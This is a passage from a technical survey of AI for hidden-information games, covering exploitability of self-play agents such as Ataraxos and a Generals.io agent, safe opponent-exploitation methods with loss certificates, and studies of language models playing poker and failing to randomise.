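Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report less favourable results in *BluffJAX*, a library of ten games with hidden information that run on graphics processors. On Kuhn poker, PPO did much better than random play, but its exploitability kept oscillating. (Random play is exploitable for 0.4583 chips per game, the average of the 1/2 that a best response wins when acting first and the 5/12 it wins when acting second.) A neural version of CFR came close to equilibrium on Kuhn poker in 100 iterations but struggled with Leduc.

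Combining PPO with *neural fictitious self-play*, which trains a second network to imitate the average of the learner's past play, helped in both games. The combination was still some way from equilibrium on Leduc. In two-player hold'em, it generally lost to ReBeL, although it had trained on ten million samples and the ReBeL opponent on five million.

Reddi and colleagues attribute ReBeL's advantage to its search, which runs CFR on the next part of the hand and needs to know the rules. They are therefore comparing a program that plans with CFR to one that doesn't plan at all. They wanted to provide baselines for other researchers, so PPO's oscillation on Kuhn poker doesn't refute the claim about carefully tuned versions. It does confirm that running PPO in self-play without much care may produce a strategy that never settles.

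CFR seems to work best when a program can list the possible hidden states, as in hold'em, because the search can then calculate the counterfactual weights instead of sampling them. Stratego has too many hidden states to list.

### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, combined policy gradient self-play with a search that doesn't need a complete list. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 163 million games against itself, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). DeepNash played about 34 times as many.

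A second neural network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate plausible arrangements and searches a short way ahead from them. The network takes the place of the range in a poker program. It can't list 10³³ probabilities, but the search needs only a manageable number of example arrangements, which the network can produce.

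This approach shares a weakness with unsafe subgame solving in Coin Toss. A network trained through self-play learns how Ataraxos arranges and moves its pieces, so its guesses may be wrong about an opponent who plays differently. A search based on wrong guesses could lead to a worse move than playing without search. Ataraxos starts from a strong strategy and searches only a short way ahead, which probably limits the damage.

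Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew four and lost one, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Two equally strong players would split 16 decisive games at least this unevenly about once in 1,900 matches. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, said that margins between top humans are usually very thin because players can't avoid taking risks.

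Human players adapt to each other over a series, but Ataraxos used the same strategy in every game, and Niemeijer knew it would. Its play still varied, since a fixed strategy can include random choices, but nothing Niemeijer did in one game affected how it played the next. If it had a habit of bluffing in some position, that habit would have lasted through the series, and he could have found it. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Sokota describes the difficulty of choosing how often to bluff: "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", which makes each bluff less valuable. Zewe also reports that the system beat top human players at other strategy games.

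### An agent for Generals.io

In the online game Generals.io, each player starts with one general on a grid, builds an army, and tries to find and capture the enemy general. Players see only the area around their own territory, and both move at the same time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained with plain policy gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

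The agent spent two months on the public ladder, which has more than 5,000 players, and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The 189–67 score leaves no doubt about who was better, but the 32–18 score is less conclusive, because two equally strong players would finish at least that far apart in about 6% of 50-game matches.

In a conference version of the paper, Straka and Schmid list the techniques they left out. The agent didn't begin by imitating human games, received no extra rewards for intermediate goals, and didn't train against a population of earlier agents. Straka and colleagues did keep a running average of the network's parameters, with more weight on recent ones, and the averaged network consistently played better than the latest one. This may smooth out some of the same fluctuations as the average in CFR, although CFR averages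 strategies rather than parameters, and its average is proven to converge.

### Whether anybody could exploit these programs

Google DeepMind described DeepNash as "very hard for an opponent to exploit" and pointed to its ranking on Gravon, but the ranking is weak evidence for this. When an opponent loses to a strategy, the result shows only that the strategy's exploitability is above some negative number, which is true of every strategy. Polaris beat professional poker players despite being highly exploitable.

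Niemeijer's match is somewhat better evidence, because he could look for weaknesses in a strategy that wouldn't change. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for Ataraxos. An equilibrium strategy would lose nothing by staying fixed, so the result is consistent with a strategy close to equilibrium, but also with one that has serious weaknesses an expert couldn't find in 20 games. The Generals.io agent faced many more opponents over two months, but they too could learn only from the results of play.

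Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers have proved that policy gradient methods with a suitable penalty approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in time polynomial in the number of states, but the proofs cover strategies stored in tables. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and its relatives have no general convergence theorem when a neural network stores the strategy. Exact measurements in liar's dice, phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex show that the learning method can produce strategies with low exploitability, but those games are far smaller than Stratego.

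A more direct test would be to train an attacker against the program, as Timbers and colleagues did for poker. The attacker could play millions of games, so it might find weaknesses that no human would, although its failure wouldn't prove that the program was safe. Attacking Ataraxos would take a lot of computation, since it searches before every move. The Generals.io agent should be a much easier target because it learned entirely by policy gradient self-play, and its designers have released a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor.

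## Playing against opponents who make mistakes

A trained attacker can practise against a fixed program for millions of games before it has to make a profit, but a player at a card table has to find an opponent's mistakes during the hands they play together, and the opponent may stop making them.

Consider a player 1 in Kuhn poker who always bets a King, never bets a Jack, and calls with a Queen two-thirds of the time. This player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to player 2's equilibrium strategy, the same as a perfect player would. The loss rises to 1/9 if player 2 instead folds every Queen to a bet.

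Now suppose player 2 folds those Queens but otherwise keeps to equilibrium, and player 1 works out what has changed. Player 1's best replies are:

- Jack: bet. This wins 1 from a Queen and loses 2 to a King, an average of −1/2, while checking averages −1.
- Queen: check, which still averages −1/3.
- King: check. A bet wins only 1, because player 2 always folds, while checking still averages 7/6.

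Player 1 then averages

(−1/2 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = +1/9,

and player 2 has turned a profit of 1/9 into a loss of the same size. Calling with some Queens gives results in between. These are player 2's average winnings in chips per 36 hands:

| Player 2 calls a bet with a Queen | Against the player who never bluffs | Against an opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of the time (equilibrium) | +2 | +2 |
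| 1/6 of the time | +3 | −1 |
| Never | +4 | −4 |

Each extra chip of profit puts three at risk.

Player 2 also needs evidence that player 1 isn't bluffing. In equilibrium, a player 1 who bets every King would also bet a third of Jacks. Player 2 would see such a bluff in 2/27 of hands (1/18 when holding a King and 1/54 when calling with a Queen). Against such a player, the chance of seeing no bluffs falls below 5% after 39 hands. Folding Queens is already right against a player who bluffs with 30% of Jacks, but telling 30% from 33% would take thousands of hands.

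### Preparing for the model to be wrong

The simplest approach is to build a model of the opponent and play a best response to it. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, build the model by combining a precomputed equilibrium with observed action frequencies, and update both the model and the response during play. Starting from equilibrium lets the program exploit opponents after a small number of hands, because it doesn't have to learn their whole strategy from scratch. However, the method doesn't limit how much the program can lose if the model is wrong.

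In 2007, Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow a model of its play with probability p and can otherwise play freely. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

In the Kuhn example, calling with fewer Queens gains one chip if player 1 still never bluffs and loses three if player 1 has adapted. The restricted response therefore stays at equilibrium when p is below 3/4 and folds every Queen when p is above 3/4. Larger games have many decisions with different thresholds, so the response changes more gradually as p rises. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested a version of this method in Leduc poker against an opponent who calls too often. At p = 0.5, it earned 46% as much as a best response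 but was only 6% as exploitable.

A later variant, the *data-biased response*, sets p separately at each information set, so a program can rely on its model more where it has data from more hands. Neither method requires a minimum number of observations. With a poor model, the program earns less or loses money, up to the exploitability of its strategy. The program has to calculate that exploitability separately, because the value of p doesn't show it.

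### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In 2015, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a program can exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, disproving their own earlier conjecture. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains the method, which depends on *gifts*. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the program's equilibrium strategies, because the program then earns more than the value of the game without risk.

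The program keeps a running total of these gifts, starting at 0. In one version, it plays an equilibrium strategy until the total at least equals the exploitability of a best response to its model of the opponent. It then plays that best response and subtracts what it might have lost from the total. Its expected winnings over the whole match therefore never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees.

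Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker starts betting Queens, and both players show their cards after each hand. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, player 1 averages −1/2 by betting a Queen and −1/3 by checking it. Player 1 has a Queen a third of the time, so player 2 adds 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 to the total for each such bet. Folding every Queen to a bet has an exploitability of 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6, so player 2 can safely do it for one hand after three such bets by player 1.

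That hand can use up the whole total even if the exploit works. The method assumes that player 1 plays perfectly with every card except the one shown. If player 1 checks with a Queen, which is not a mistake, and then shows it, player 2 has to subtract the full 1/6.

A player 1 whose only fault is never bluffing gives no gifts. Betting Kings, checking Jacks and calling with a Queen two-thirds of the time are all best responses to player 2's equilibrium strategy, so the total of gifts stays at 0 and player 2 can never fold the extra Queens. The method can use gifts from one kind of mistake to exploit another, but it cannot exploit an opponent who makes only mistakes that equilibrium play doesn't punish.

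This method is safe even without enough data for an accurate model of the opponent. But the program misses many gifts when the opponent's cards stay hidden, because it has to assume the opponent held whichever hand made the action most sensible.

An older method by Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling adds a small allowance to the total after every round, so a program can start exploiting its opponent before it has received any gifts. The average allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so the guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

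These methods also need the exact value of the game and an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini instead measure gifts against the worst-case result of the program's starting strategy, which can be any fixed strategy. This makes the method usable in larger games but weakens its guarantee. If a best response could win 100 mbb/g from the starting strategy, an opponent who breaks even against it appears to be giving away 100 mbb/g, and the program may risk that amount.

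### Exploits with a certificate

Li and Huang let the user set a limit on exploitability, and check each new strategy against it before playing. Their program, CS-RNR, works as follows in Leduc poker:

1. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, by betting round, strength of hand and whether the opponent faces a bet, and counts the actions in each.
2. It looks for actions that are clearly more or less common than in equilibrium, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during the match. Its model includes only the smallest deviation consistent with the data.
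3. It calculates restricted responses to that model for several values of p.
4. It computes an exact best response to each candidate strategy and rejects any candidate that could lose more than the limit.

The last step produces the *certificate*, a limit on how far the program's expected result can fall below the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. The calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a mistaken model can reduce profit but cannot invalidate the limit.

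They tested it in 800-hand matches against 24 artificial opponents. Half played equilibrium except for one or two blunders, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and the other half deviated slightly at many decisions. The limit was 0.15 chips per hand. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of each match, compared with equilibrium play:

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
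|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of profit, then play a best response | 0.034 | not certified |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The third method earned slightly more than CS-RNR with the same model, but an opponent who adapted could have won more than 2 chips per hand from it. A best response to a nearly perfect opponent is often extreme, such as folding every Queen because player 1 bluffs a little too rarely. Playing that response only half the time still leaves half of its exploitability.

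Li and Huang also tested opponents who set traps. One opponent made obvious mistakes, then switched to a best response once the program started exploiting them. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same program without a limit lost 1.25. In 36,000 such hands across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and liar's dice, no expected loss exceeded the certificate by more than the solver's tolerance.

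The limit applies to each hand, so the permitted losses can add up. Over 800 hands with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program could fall as much as 120 chips behind equilibrium play on average, while the gift method would not fall behind. However, CS-RNR can exploit opponents who give no gifts.

CS-RNR needs a lot of data to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires on the order of a thousand observations, but an 800-hand match provides only tens for each group. Of the 12 opponents with many small deviations, CS-RNR had begun to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made rare blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.30 chips per hand, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

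The certificate also requires computing an exact best response, which takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in no-limit hold'em. Local best response and trained attackers cannot replace it because they give only lower bounds on its value.

### Learning to recognise bad players

Other programs learn during training to recognise and exploit different kinds of opponents, without calculating a limit on their own losses. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used PPO to train a network that reads the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The network trained against copies of itself and a set of deliberately weak players.

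One such opponent, the "Nit", bets and calls only with a King. Averaged over both seats of Kuhn poker, an equilibrium strategy breaks exactly even against the Nit, while a best response wins 1/4 of a chip per hand. As player 2, the best response bets after every check and folds to a bet unless it has the King. It wins a chip in the two thirds of hands where the Nit has no King and loses one in the rest, for an average gain of 1/3. As player 1, it bluffs with the Jack and gains 1/6 on average.

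The table gives AlphaExploitem's average winnings in big blinds per hand, with and without access to the earlier hands:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |

The program uses what it has seen, and in Leduc this carries over to players it never faced in training. Almost all the test opponents followed a fixed strategy. One switched between reckless and timid play every 50 hands, but none tried to take advantage of the way the program exploited them.

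*StratFormer* shows that the results of this approach can vary widely between opponents. Against 12 new opponents in Leduc, it gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. Most of that came from one very aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium, apparently because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded.

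### Language models against a poker solver

Researchers designed the mistakes of all these opponents. Language models make mistakes that nobody planned, and several groups measured them in 2026.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. This program approximates equilibrium play and had beaten Slumbot, another poker program, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). The models received a text description of each hand and had no tools. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/g, about twice as much as a player who always folded would lose. GPT-5.3, the best model in the test, lost 160 mbb/g.

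In May 2026, Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested newer models against the same opponent. They also tried giving the models advice from a library that expert players had written, which covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 kinds of hand. Ordinary code identified the situation, selected the relevant advice and narrowed the choice to reasonable actions. These are the results in mbb/g, with standard errors:

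| Model | Ordinary prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Rules without a language model | | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 alone did as well as the rules alone, and the two together did better. Even without the rules, GPT-5.5 lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, though GPT-5.5 and Slumbot never played each other. Results improved quickly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, so models released since May probably lose less.

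Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misstated its own hand in its written reasoning about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. Li and colleagues quote an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the table, but wrote in its reasoning that it had a king and a queen that matched nothing on the table.

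These matches cannot measure how exploitable the models are. Provost and colleagues distinguish between actions that lose money even against an equilibrium opponent and reasonable actions taken with the wrong frequency. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it punishes only the first kind. GPT-5.3 reraised before the flop with only its very best hands and randomised much less than GTO Wizard AI did. An opponent who noticed could fold to those reraises, just as player 2 in Kuhn poker can fold a Queen to an opponent who never bluffs.

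### Whether language models can randomise

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this directly in November 2026 with a small game. In one version, the payoffs in dollars to the row player and the column player are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

By the indifference method, the row player should choose Top half the time and the column player should choose Left one time in eight. The row player can win the large prize of 80, but the prize changes only how often the column player chooses each option.

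All six models in the test, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people also chose Top. If the row player chooses Top 95% of the time, a column player who always chooses Right averages $19.50 instead of the equilibrium $15, and the row player averages $10.50 instead of $18.75.

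Choosing an action without randomizing isn't necessarily a mistake in a game played only once, since an opponent usually can't predict a stranger's choice. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, so someone who has played against one copy can predict what another will do.

The models also failed when Foster told them which probabilities to use. Across eight unequal splits, from 1% to 99%, a player following the instructions would pick the less likely option about 166 times in 960. GPT-6 Luna picked it six times, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. A Kuhn player who knew the equilibrium at a = 1/3 but always picked the more likely option would never bluff with a Jack and would always call with a Queen. That player would lose 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response, three times the equilibrium loss.

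A random number generator mostly fixed this second problem. With one, GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely option 178 times. In the game, however, the models could decide whether to use it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and GPT-6 Luna in most, and Foster could not find a reliable way to profit from either. Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in only 38% of its decisions when the large prize was at its highest. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash and the three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

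### Reasoning that doesn't match the play

Foster read a sample of replies from the versions without a generator. All those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all those from Claude Haiku 5.5 as column player, worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave reasons for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply described the equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

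In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. One of the games was a version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds. They trained linear predictors to guess an opponent's card from a model's internal activity. These guesses were more accurate than the model's own stated guesses, so its answers left out information it had already extracted from the betting. The models also made poor use of that information. Across the games in the study, acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff about 95% of the time.

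Better explanations can help if they come from a solver. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, asked language models for the probability of each action in hold'em situations. They then supplied short rules, derived from a solver's strategy, about why similar hands should be played differently. Across eight model configurations, the average distance from the solver's probabilities fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the rate at which models identified the solver's most common action rose from 57% to 76%. The method uses the solver's answer for each hand to select the rules, so a model playing on its own could not get the same help.
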